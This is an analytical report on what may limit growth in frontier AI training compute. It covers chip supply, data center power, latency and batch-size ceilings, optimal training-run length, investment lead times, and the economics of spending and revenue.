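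Epoch AI's 26% share looks high compared with what developers have done since. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on chips equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s, about 15% of its fleet at the end of 2025 and about 2% of all AI chips then running in data centers. Epoch AI was estimating what was possible, and a company could use far more of its fleet for a larger run. But the 26% doesn't account for what the company would lose by taking chips away from customers and experiments.

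### What companies have built since 2024

Chip production has grown about as fast as the 2024 report assumed. Epoch AI has measured 2.5-fold yearly growth since the surge of 2023, within the report's range of 1.9 to 2.9. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI considers the signs of this statistically insignificant and notes that they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Output can still jump, as it did at Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. It did so by shipping about 65% more chips and shifting to faster models.

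The largest sites have grown faster than expected. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 systems built since 2019 and fits trends to those that ranked in the top ten when they opened. In that group, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total speed grew 2.5-fold a year. Power needs doubled each year, and hardware costs rose 1.9-fold.

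Pilz and colleagues then extended these trends from the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW. By June 2030, the leading system would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. At 40% utilization using 8-bit numbers, it could complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in about five months. They thought chip production could meet this demand, since 2 million chips would be 1% to 27% of a year's output. They expected power to become the main constraint and to push developers toward training across several sites.

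The table compares their projections with the largest sites that Epoch AI tracks. Computing figures come from Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites and its November dashboard. Power figures come from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, with cooling and other overhead added at that source's usual rates.

| Date | Projected computing speed (H100-equivalents) | Projected power | Largest sites built or planned |
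|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 600 MW | Meta Prometheus: 760,000 (May 2026) |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.5 million, about 1.3 GW (November 2026) |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW | Meta Hyperion: 3.7 million (planned for January 2028); Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin: about 2.7 GW (planned for mid-2028) |
| June 2029 | 8 million | 5 GW | |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW | |

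Colossus 2 passed the projection for mid-2027 more than half a year early, on both computing speed and power. Its size did not surprise everyone, since Epoch AI had forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents for it in 2026. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI expects four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values, and the 2025 projections may count H100-equivalents slightly differently. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the tracked sites hold about 44% of the world's AI compute, so a larger site could be missing from the data.

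A single site could plausibly become large enough for a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP. Completing that run in six months would take about 16 million H100-equivalents, a little over four times what Meta plans for Hyperion in January 2028. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the capacity of the largest site is due to grow about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach 16 million H100-equivalents in late 2029, just in time for a run that finished in 2030. That growth is slower than in the recent past, when the largest site's capacity doubled every seven months, but companies may still announce larger sites for 2028 and 2029.

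Rising efficiency has let computing speed grow faster than power use. The record for computing speed at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for power has doubled every ten. Dividing the first annual growth factor by the second gives an improvement of about 43% a year in computing speed per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates the gain for AI hardware at roughly 40% a year, compared with 28% in the 2024 report. Over six years, efficiency would improve 7.5-fold at 40% a year, compared with about fourfold at 28%. At the 40% rate, the 5 GW site in the earlier example could perform more than 4×10²⁹ FLOP in 300 days.

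Sites differ considerably in how much power they need for the same amount of compute. Colossus 2 needs about 630 W for its computing hardware per H100-equivalent. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 (1,037 MW against 946 MW), but it will need about 1,130 W per H100-equivalent when it is complete in 2028. A compute forecast based on gigawatts can therefore be off by nearly a factor of two if it assumes the wrong chips.

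Forecasts of total AI power have also risen. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) prepared with Epoch AI, put US capacity for AI at 5 GW in 2025 and projected more than 50 GW by 2030. The 2024 report had projected about 30 GW. The 2025 report also projected that a single training run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030.

EPRI projected power growth by dividing compute growth of 4.2-fold a year by the expected annual gains in chip efficiency (33 to 52%) and run length (10 to 20%). This gives 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold of recent years. Runs had been getting longer by 25 to 50% a year, which spread the same work over more days. As run length grows more slowly, developers need more power at any one time. Splitting a run between sites can reduce the power needed at each one, and developers have already synchronized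 training between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart.

### Which limit is tighter

In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the most recent broad assessment, the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 120 GW of data center capacity worldwide and expects another 120 GW by 2030, three quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). The IEA also tracks 93 large AI sites, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when they are finished, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

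These capacities are maximums. The IEA expects data centers to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 114 GW, or slightly less than half of the 240 GW they could draw by then. Grids have to be able to supply the maximum, and many can't yet. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, the capacity of planned data centers far exceeds the peak demand the grid can support, and the agency says not all of them will be built.

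News reports on the IEA's outlook differ on the main constraint. Tom's Hardware concludes that the bottleneck is grids, not chips. The passages that Asianet Newsable quotes give more weight to chips. In them, the IEA expects shortages of advanced packaging, memory and power equipment to last for years, and says that these shortages "moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption". This implies that the agency would expect data centers to use more electricity if chipmakers could package more chips.

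A rough calculation suggests that power will be a tighter limit than chip supply by the end of the decade. Chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, they will reach about 80 million in 2027 and 200 million in 2028. If efficiency also keeps improving 40% a year, the chips sold in 2027 would need about 50 GW and those sold in 2028 about 90 GW. The IEA expects the world to add about 90 GW for AI by 2030, which these sales would use up around the middle of 2028. Retiring old chips would free little power, because most chips in use would be new. Chip sales would therefore have to slow down unless companies add power faster than the IEA expects.

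We can't tell from the calculation which of these will happen, since the IEA's figure already allows for a chip shortage. Epoch AI also thought in 2024 that power might be the easier of the two limits to relax. The energy industry is less concentrated than chipmaking, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. New chip factories need large investments and highly specialized workers. For the next year or two, packaging and memory may hold back growth as much as electricity does. After that, electricity is the more likely limit, given the gap between chip sales and planned power capacity, and Pilz and colleagues take the same view.

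How much power and chip supply limit training depends on how fast compute grows. A 2030 run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, which corresponds to growth of about fourfold a year, would need about 7 GW for six months under the 2024 efficiency assumptions, or slightly less than 4 GW if efficiency improves 40% a year. That is at most 8% of the AI capacity that the IEA expects the world to add, and a wealthy developer might secure it. If compute instead grew fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would reach 1.2×10³⁰ FLOP by the start of 2030. A six-month run would then need about 95 million H100-equivalents and 20 to 40 GW, between a quarter and almost half of that expected addition.

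## Limits on the speed and length of a single training run

Even with unlimited chips and power, a developer could train a model only up to a certain size. Some of the work in training cannot start until other work has finished, and adding chips does not remove that wait. A longer run allows a larger model, but chips and methods keep improving, so a run that lasts too long produces a worse model than one that starts later.

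### Why more chips eventually stop helping

A training run updates the model in steps, one per batch of tokens, and each step must wait for the previous step's update. The work within a step is also sequential, because each layer of a language model takes the previous layer's output as its input. The chips process the layers in order to make predictions, then in reverse to calculate the corrections.

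Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the minimum time for one training step. They treat each layer as two multiplications of matrices, which are tables of numbers. They found that even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an Nvidia A100 chip. Exchanging results with other chips takes several more, so they allow 9 microseconds per multiplication. A model with 100 layers needs 400 multiplications in sequence, 200 in the forward pass and 200 in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share the work.

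A three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can process 8.6×10¹⁵ tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model makes the best use of compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. That much data would suit a model with 430 trillion parameters, and the 6ND rule then gives a ceiling of about 2×10³¹ FLOP. In general,

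maximum compute = 0.019 × (b/n × t/τ)²

where b is the batch size in tokens, n the number of layers, t the length of the run and τ the minimum time per multiplication. The number of chips does not appear. The square arises because more steps allow more data, and the best model size grows in proportion to the data. Doubling the batch therefore quadruples the ceiling. Cutting τ tenfold, about the most Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect from anything like present technology, would raise it a hundredfold.

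This ceiling is about a million times GPT-4's training compute. Training compute growing 5x a year from GPT-4 would reach it in late 2031, or in early 2033 at 4x a year.

A run at the ceiling would also leave most of its chips idle at any given time, because the chips holding one layer wait while the others work. Developers avoid this by cutting each batch into small pieces and sending them through the layers one after another, as on an assembly line. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, this triples the shortest possible step time, which lowers the limit by a factor of nine, to roughly 3×10³⁰ FLOP.

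Epoch AI's 2024 report used the same approach to estimate its latency range, with different inputs. In one example, a training run lasts nine months, with batches of 60 million tokens, the rumored figure for GPT-4, and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer. The largest possible model would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6×10³¹ FLOP to train. This assumes that after each multiplication, chips exchange results only with others in the same eight-chip server. If they must also communicate between servers, the delay rises to about 400 microseconds per layer and the compute limit falls to 7×10³⁰ FLOP. In a standard network, each doubling of the number of servers involved adds about 10 microseconds per exchange, so a bigger cluster can make each step slower. Larger servers or more direct connections would reduce the delay.

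### How large a batch can usefully be

The ceiling depends heavily on batch size, because tokens in the same batch can be processed in parallel. Each training step adjusts the model using an estimate from a sample of text, and a larger sample makes that estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is accurate enough, adding more tokens to the batch helps little. The batch size at which returns start to diminish quickly is called the critical batch size.

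Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a relationship first published in 2018. To reach a given prediction error with batch size B, a model needs

tokens = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

D_min is the smallest number of tokens that training could need, and S_min is the smallest number of steps. At the critical batch size, training takes 2 D_min tokens and 2 S_min steps. With a batch four times larger, it takes 5 D_min tokens and 1.25 S_min steps, so the developer would use 2.5 times as much compute to cut the number of steps by three-eighths.

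Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, define the critical batch size more strictly, as the largest batch that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would. In models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, they found that it grew when they added data but barely changed when they enlarged the model and kept the data fixed. In their fit for a 302-million-parameter model, it rises as the 0.47 power of the number of tokens, so a hundred times more data allows batches almost nine times larger.

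Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows roughly as the one-third power of the data. This nearly cancels the growth in the number of layers, so their basic calculation holds both batch size and layer count fixed. More recent results suggest that the critical batch size grows faster. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares four formulas for the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data. Their exponents range from 0.38 to 0.69, and Schaipp's own is 0.57. The optimal batch size is smaller than the critical one, but it seems to grow with data in a similar way.

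At this scale, small differences in the exponent change the ceiling enormously. With Zhang and colleagues' exponent of 0.47, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's general formula gives a ceiling of about 2×10³³ FLOP. With the fastest growth, reported by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, they get 3×10³⁶ FLOP, a run that would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. These are very long extrapolations. Zhang and colleagues trained their 302-million-parameter models on up to about 24 billion tokens, and a run at the original ceiling would use several hundred thousand times as many.

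The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns each estimate into new parameter values. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares the widely used AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, which still worked well at much larger batch sizes. In one test, with a 72-billion-parameter model and a trillion training tokens, Muon used twice AdamW's batch size. If developers could also double the batch size in the largest runs, the latency ceiling would rise fourfold.

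### Where efficiency starts to fall

Well below the ceiling, chips start waiting for data. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so it stays busy only if the matrices it multiplies have at least around 900 rows and columns. Dividing a run among more chips gives each one smaller matrices, which reduces the arithmetic more than the data it needs. Each chip then spends more of its time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

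Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among chips. For H100s in servers of eight, a three-month run larger than about 2×10²⁸ FLOP falls below 80% of a single chip's efficiency. The threshold for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3×10²⁸ FLOP. Computing speed roughly tripled from A100 to H100 servers, but network speed only doubled.

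| Assumptions for a three-month run on H100s | Efficiency starts to fall at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Servers of eight, 2024 networks | 2×10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1×10²⁹ |
| Links across the cluster as fast as those inside a server | 4×10²⁹ |
| Faster links and shorter delays together | 5×10³¹ |
| 2024 networks, with batches growing as fast as DeepSeek reported | 3×10³³ |

These figures are for models that use all their parameters for every token. Models that use only some of them start to lose efficiency at 7×10²⁸ FLOP on 2024 networks. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the threshold, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce performance.

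Training runs can go past the threshold, but they become more expensive. When the links between chips are the bottleneck, efficiency typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. In the cube-root case, eight times as many chips still do four times as much work in the same time. Once training reaches the latency ceiling, adding chips no longer speeds it up.

GPT-6 Astra's training compute is estimated at no more than about 3×10²⁷ FLOP, well below the threshold. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, would be ten times the threshold. Better networks could raise the threshold enough to allow such a run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that the fastest server-to-server links on sale in 2024 would allow efficient runs of about 10³⁰ FLOP. A run of that size would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

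A longer run would also raise the efficiency threshold. In the simplified version of their model, both the threshold and the latency ceiling rise with the square of the run's length, so training for nine months instead of three would raise the threshold ninefold, to about 2×10²⁹.

### The best length for a run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer who must finish by a fixed date and can choose when to start. Starting early gives more training time, while starting late gives access to better chips and methods. If effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, becomes available at a continuous growth rate g, and a run keeps what it had at the start, then a run of length t achieves

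total effective compute ∝ t × e^(−gt)

The first factor is training time, and the second is the penalty for starting with older technology. The derivative is e^(−gt) × (1 − gt), which is zero when

t = 1/g

If a developer starts a t-day training run one day later but keeps the same end date, the run loses a fraction 1/t of its training time but gains a fraction g in speed, where g is the rate of progress per day. If the run is longer than 1/g days, the gain is larger than the loss and waiting is worthwhile. Faster progress makes each day of waiting more valuable, so the best run is shorter.

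If effective compute multiplies by G each year, its continuous growth rate is g = ln G, and the optimal length of a training run is 1/g years. An optimal length of nine months means g = 1/0.75 = 1.33, or growth of about 3.8x a year. At 2x a year, the optimal length would be about 17 months, and at 10x, about five months.

Sevilla and colleagues applied the formula to growth rates estimated by 2022:

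| What improves while the developer waits | Combined growth per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3× | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 2.3× | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 3.7× | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | 6.4× | 6.5 months |

Epoch AI later updated the second case, with methods improving 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improving 1.35x a year. Together these improvements come to about 4x a year, which gives a best run length of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left out budgets because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way, so it doesn't have to wait for more money.

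Budget growth still affects the best length for a run if the training method is fixed at the start, as Sevilla and colleagues showed in a 2026 addition to their analysis. When budgets are rising, most of the chips arrive late in a run, so starting early adds little compute but makes all those later chips use an older method. With the 2022 growth rates, accounting for this shortens the best run from 1.2 years to 10.2 months. With Epoch AI's newer rates, including training budgets that grow 3.5x a year, the same equation gives about six and a half months.

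None of these lengths is a sharp limit. In the simple formula, a run half as long as the optimum still achieves 82% as much effective compute, and one twice as long achieves 74%. A company could therefore release a model months earlier and lose little effective compute. Uncertainty about future progress also favors shorter runs. So does renting, because a developer can wait for better chips and then rent many of them briefly. But a company that only wanted to maximize FLOP could train for longer, because better methods do not increase the FLOP count.

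Sevilla and colleagues assume a fixed deadline, though developers can often postpone a release. They defend this assumption by arguing that many companies start runs at different times, so among the models released in any given quarter, the one with the most compute will tend to come from a run close to the best length.

### What happens when runs stop getting longer

Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x a year (90% interval: 1.3x to 1.5x) among 38 leading language models released since 2020. At that pace, runs would reach the 8.6-month optimum in May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). If training compute grows 5x a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth would slow to about 3.6x a year (5 ÷ 1.4) once runs stopped getting longer. After four years of this slower growth, the largest run would use 3.8 times less compute than on the 5x trend.

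This may already be happening. The trend implies that a model released in September 2026 would train for about seven months. Infobae's figure for GPT-6 Astra would make its run only about as long as GPT-4's. If that is right, compute grew from GPT-4 to Astra at roughly the pace expected without longer runs. LifeArchitect's figure of six months is much closer to the trend.

An earlier version of the analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, assumed a limit of one year and projected that developers would reach it around March 2029. It gives two 90% intervals for the date, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030. The longer limit explains only about half of the gap between this date and the newer estimate, because runs would reach a year around May 2028 on the newer trend. The rest comes from the earlier version's method, which looked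 for the point where two fitted compute trends crossed.

Developers could keep compute growing 5x a year by increasing the number of chips per run faster, either in larger clusters or across several sites. Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiple clusters, as had OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Sites can limit the delay from distance by exchanging their corrections to the model once per training step instead of after every layer. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km ring connecting the main US data center hubs, where each exchange would take about a tenth of a second. If that delay were the only limit, a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens could still reach about 6×10³¹ FLOP. Finding enough chips would be harder, because the computing speed used for one run would have to grow fivefold each year, while the world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025.

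## Money, construction times and the share of world compute

Developers who want to use more chips in each training run have to order them and build sites for them well before any model earns money. How fast training compute grows therefore depends on how much investors will risk and how long construction takes. Epoch AI has published two economic arguments that this growth will slow. One is based on the delay between investing and seeing a return, and the other on how much more of the world's compute the leading companies can take.

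### What companies spend now

The compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and the next generation of models may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5x a year. At that rate, the cost of a leading run would rise from $500 million in early 2026 to $10 billion by mid-2028 and $75 billion by early 2030.

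Final training runs are still a small part of what these companies spend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. In November 2026, Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x a year, slower than Anthropic's 4x.

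Growth rates for the same company and year differ widely depending on what is measured. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and the estimates it supports. Spending covers the whole year, while power and capacity are for the end of the year.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cloud spending | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4× |
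| OpenAI, power | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.2× |
| OpenAI, H100-equivalents estimated from power | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5× |
| OpenAI, H100-equivalents estimated from spending | 506,000 | 1.64 million | 3.2× |
| Anthropic, cloud spending | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 2.7× |
| Anthropic, H100-equivalents | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 5.7× |

Capacity grew faster than spending partly because newer chips do more work per dollar. The two estimates of OpenAI's capacity are nearly equal for the end of 2025 and differ mainly for 2024. Epoch AI prefers the one based on power, because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity directly. Anthropic's growth rate is less certain, because the estimate of its 2024 capacity is based on reported spending and the 2025 estimate is based mostly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity.

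### Why bigger investments take longer

Edelman and Ho argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that companies' compute would soon grow more slowly. Their first reason is that nobody knows how much models trained with far more compute would earn. The second phase of xAI's Colossus site needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so scaling it up a thousandfold would cost around $10 trillion. GATE, an economic model, predicts that the optimal AI investment today is $25 trillion, but Edelman and Ho consider this dubious. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

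Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to proceed in steps of perhaps tenfold. At each step, the company builds capacity, releases a product and sees what it earns, and investors then decide whether to pay for more. They can't judge a step until its capacity is in use, and the time this takes, called the lead time, grows with the size of the investment:

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
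|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho base these times on individual cases. Google Cloud asks for at most three days' notice to reserve chips. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to a research cluster. ASML, the main supplier of advanced chipmaking machines, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. TSMC expected to spend about three years building its factory in Arizona, and permits can add years.

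They conclude that lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. A straight line fitted to the midpoints of the table's ranges gives the same answer, but this result depends heavily on the row for the new chip factory. Without that row, lead time grows by only about nine months per tenfold increase.

In 2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and Edelman and Ho estimated that this was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in 5.3 years, around 2030. They found that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

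A simplified version of the calculation gives the same date. Suppose that each 2.2-fold step takes one year at first, and that every tenfold increase in the total adds a year to the length of a step. Then

total time = n × (1 + L/2)

where n is the number of years that steady growth would need and L is the number of tenfold increases. The division by two appears because the extra lead time builds up gradually from zero to L years. Here n is 5.3 and L is 1.8, so the total is about 10 years. Growth falls from 2.2x a year to about 1.5x when the company has $150 billion of compute, and to 1.3x at $1 trillion.

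Edelman and Ho say the effect could be smaller, with each tenfold increase adding as little as four months. The simplified formula would then give a date around 2032. They also point out that the argument applies to a company's total compute. A company could keep its training runs growing 5x a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of its chips. The $500 million cost of a leading run is about 1% of OpenAI's planned spending for 2026. That seems to leave room for many more years of growth, although serving customers and running experiments require much of the rest.

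### How the argument has held up

OpenAI's compute spending has grown faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. Their 2.2x a year is the growth in annual compute spending from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Spending grew 2.4x in 2025 and will roughly triple in 2026. Capacity grew roughly fourfold, but comparing that with 2.2x is misleading because their figure measures dollars.

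Edelman and Ho used annual spending to estimate how fast the value of OpenAI's compute was growing. Applying the simplified formula to spending in the same way gives about $30 billion for mid-2026, but OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion that year. Starting from $50 billion instead and growing 3x a year, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in early 2029 if lead times stayed the same. If lead times grew by a year for each tenfold increase, it would reach $1 trillion around the start of 2031. The newer figures therefore move the trillion-dollar date about four years earlier, but longer lead times still delay it by nearly two years.

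Large sites have also gone up quickly. A gigawatt data center takes 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's November dashboard, and needs about $38 billion of up-front capital, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That cost is above the $10–30 billion in Edelman and Ho's table, but the construction time is near the low end of their range. Meta's Hyperion, one of their main examples of slow construction, is now planned for January 2028, while they expected it in late 2029 or 2030.

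Construction time is only part of lead time. Epoch AI measures construction from when satellite images or permits first show land clearing or building work until the site reaches 1 GW. An investor's wait begins earlier, while the developer raises money and secures land and power, and ends later, after the company has trained and released a model. Delays can also hold up companies that have the money. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capital spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

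Companies are clearly committing to later investments before the earlier ones have paid off, which seems to weaken the premise that investors wait for returns. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have disclosed more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Alphabet's exceed $1 trillion, about eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's exceed $800 billion, nearly half of it for data center leases that have not started and that run for up to 30 years. Some of the money will go to things other than compute, such as consumer devices and content licenses.

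Lenders have been willing to do the same. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt. About $34.5 billion is for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. The other $15.2 billion is for data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity. The TPU lenders release the money in about 16 stages, but each stage depends on chip deliveries, not on revenue from Anthropic's models.

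Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The TPU example is weaker evidence about larger sums, because stronger companies carry much of the risk. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the TPU debt, and Google supports the data center leases. Investors lent only $4.5 billion for the TPUs without Broadcom's backing, and they charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the backed debt. Part of the difference is because the backed lenders are repaid first.

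Investors have also become more selective, rewarding companies with clear AI revenue and punishing those whose returns look distant, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. OpenAI raised $11 billion of the $30 billion it hoped for in its latest funding round, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*.

The longest lead time in the table, four to five years for a new chip factory, has yet to be tested. If OpenAI's annual compute spending grows 3x a year, it would pass $300 billion in early 2028, the level at which Edelman and Ho expected companies to need new chip factories. Work on a factory opening then would have had to start in 2023 or 2024.

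### How long companies can outgrow the world

The other argument comes from Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis of who uses the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only by increasing their share of it. If a group of companies starts with a share s and multiplies its compute by a each year while the world total multiplies by b, then

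share after t years = s × (a/b)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's example of two companies that start with a 20% share, a is 4 and b is 3, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and would reach 100% after 5.6 years.

These dates depend mostly on the gap between the two growth rates. The table compares the example with a case that also starts from 20% but uses the slower world growth of 2.6x that Epoch AI measured in the year to autumn 2026.

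| Growth of the two companies | Growth of the world total | Share doubles after | Share reaches 80% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× a year | 2.6× a year | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3× a year | 2.6× a year | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |

The starting share is realistic. Epoch AI estimated in September that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 18 to 24% of the 12 to 16 million running worldwide. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI brings the total to 6.1 million, or 38 to 51%. If the five labs' compute grew 4x a year while the world total grew 3x, they would need every AI chip in the world at some point between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

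AI developers would struggle to keep expanding their compute well before they held all the world's AI chips, because other users won't give up all of theirs. Google and Meta need chips to recommend content and choose advertisements, and cloud customers run open models and systems for biology and robotics. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that supply was already tight. A company can still expand its compute by outbidding others, even if the world's stock of chips doesn't grow. Anthropic did this when it agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

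Once the leading companies hold most of the world's compute, they can keep growing 4x a year only if the total grows at about that pace too. The required increase in spending follows from

growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ growth in performance per dollar

If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate of 1.49x a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7x a year. At the longer-run rate of about 1.3x, spending would have to grow 3.1x a year. Epoch AI more cautiously says that spending would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. From that base, growth of 2.7x a year would take spending to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's current economic output.

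### Whether spending and revenue can keep up

Capital spending has recently come closer to this pace than Epoch AI expected in May, when it was growing about 70% a year. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It expects growth to slow to 60% in 2027, bringing spending to more than $1.5 trillion. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, that 60% increase would buy about 2.4 times as much new computing power as in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic could then keep growing 3x or 4x a year only by taking a larger share.

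Quarterly spending has also grown rapidly, but estimates of the growth differ. Fitzgerald finds that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Understanding AI includes Oracle and gets $230 billion, an increase of 118%. The two must be counting differently, because their growth rates imply that the five companies together spent less a year earlier than four of them did. Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Meta raised its spending forecast earlier in the year partly because it expected chips and memory to cost more.

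Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in as cash, which Google had never done before in its 22 years as a public company. Capital spending by the five cloud companies came to 2.3% of US economic output over the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025. Further growth on this scale depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders, who want to see revenue.

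So far, revenue has grown faster than most forecasts. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The totals are approximate because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its share. Industry-wide AI revenue reached a rate of $345 billion a year in October, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. The research group Exponential View calculated that Anthropic's revenue has to grow only about 2% a month through 2030 to cover the company's costs.

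Growth shows signs of slowing, however. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion that quarter but returned to an operating loss. Among 85,000 businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely risen since July and is now 45%. Higher spending by existing customers has offset much of the shortfall in new ones. Customers who bought from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later.

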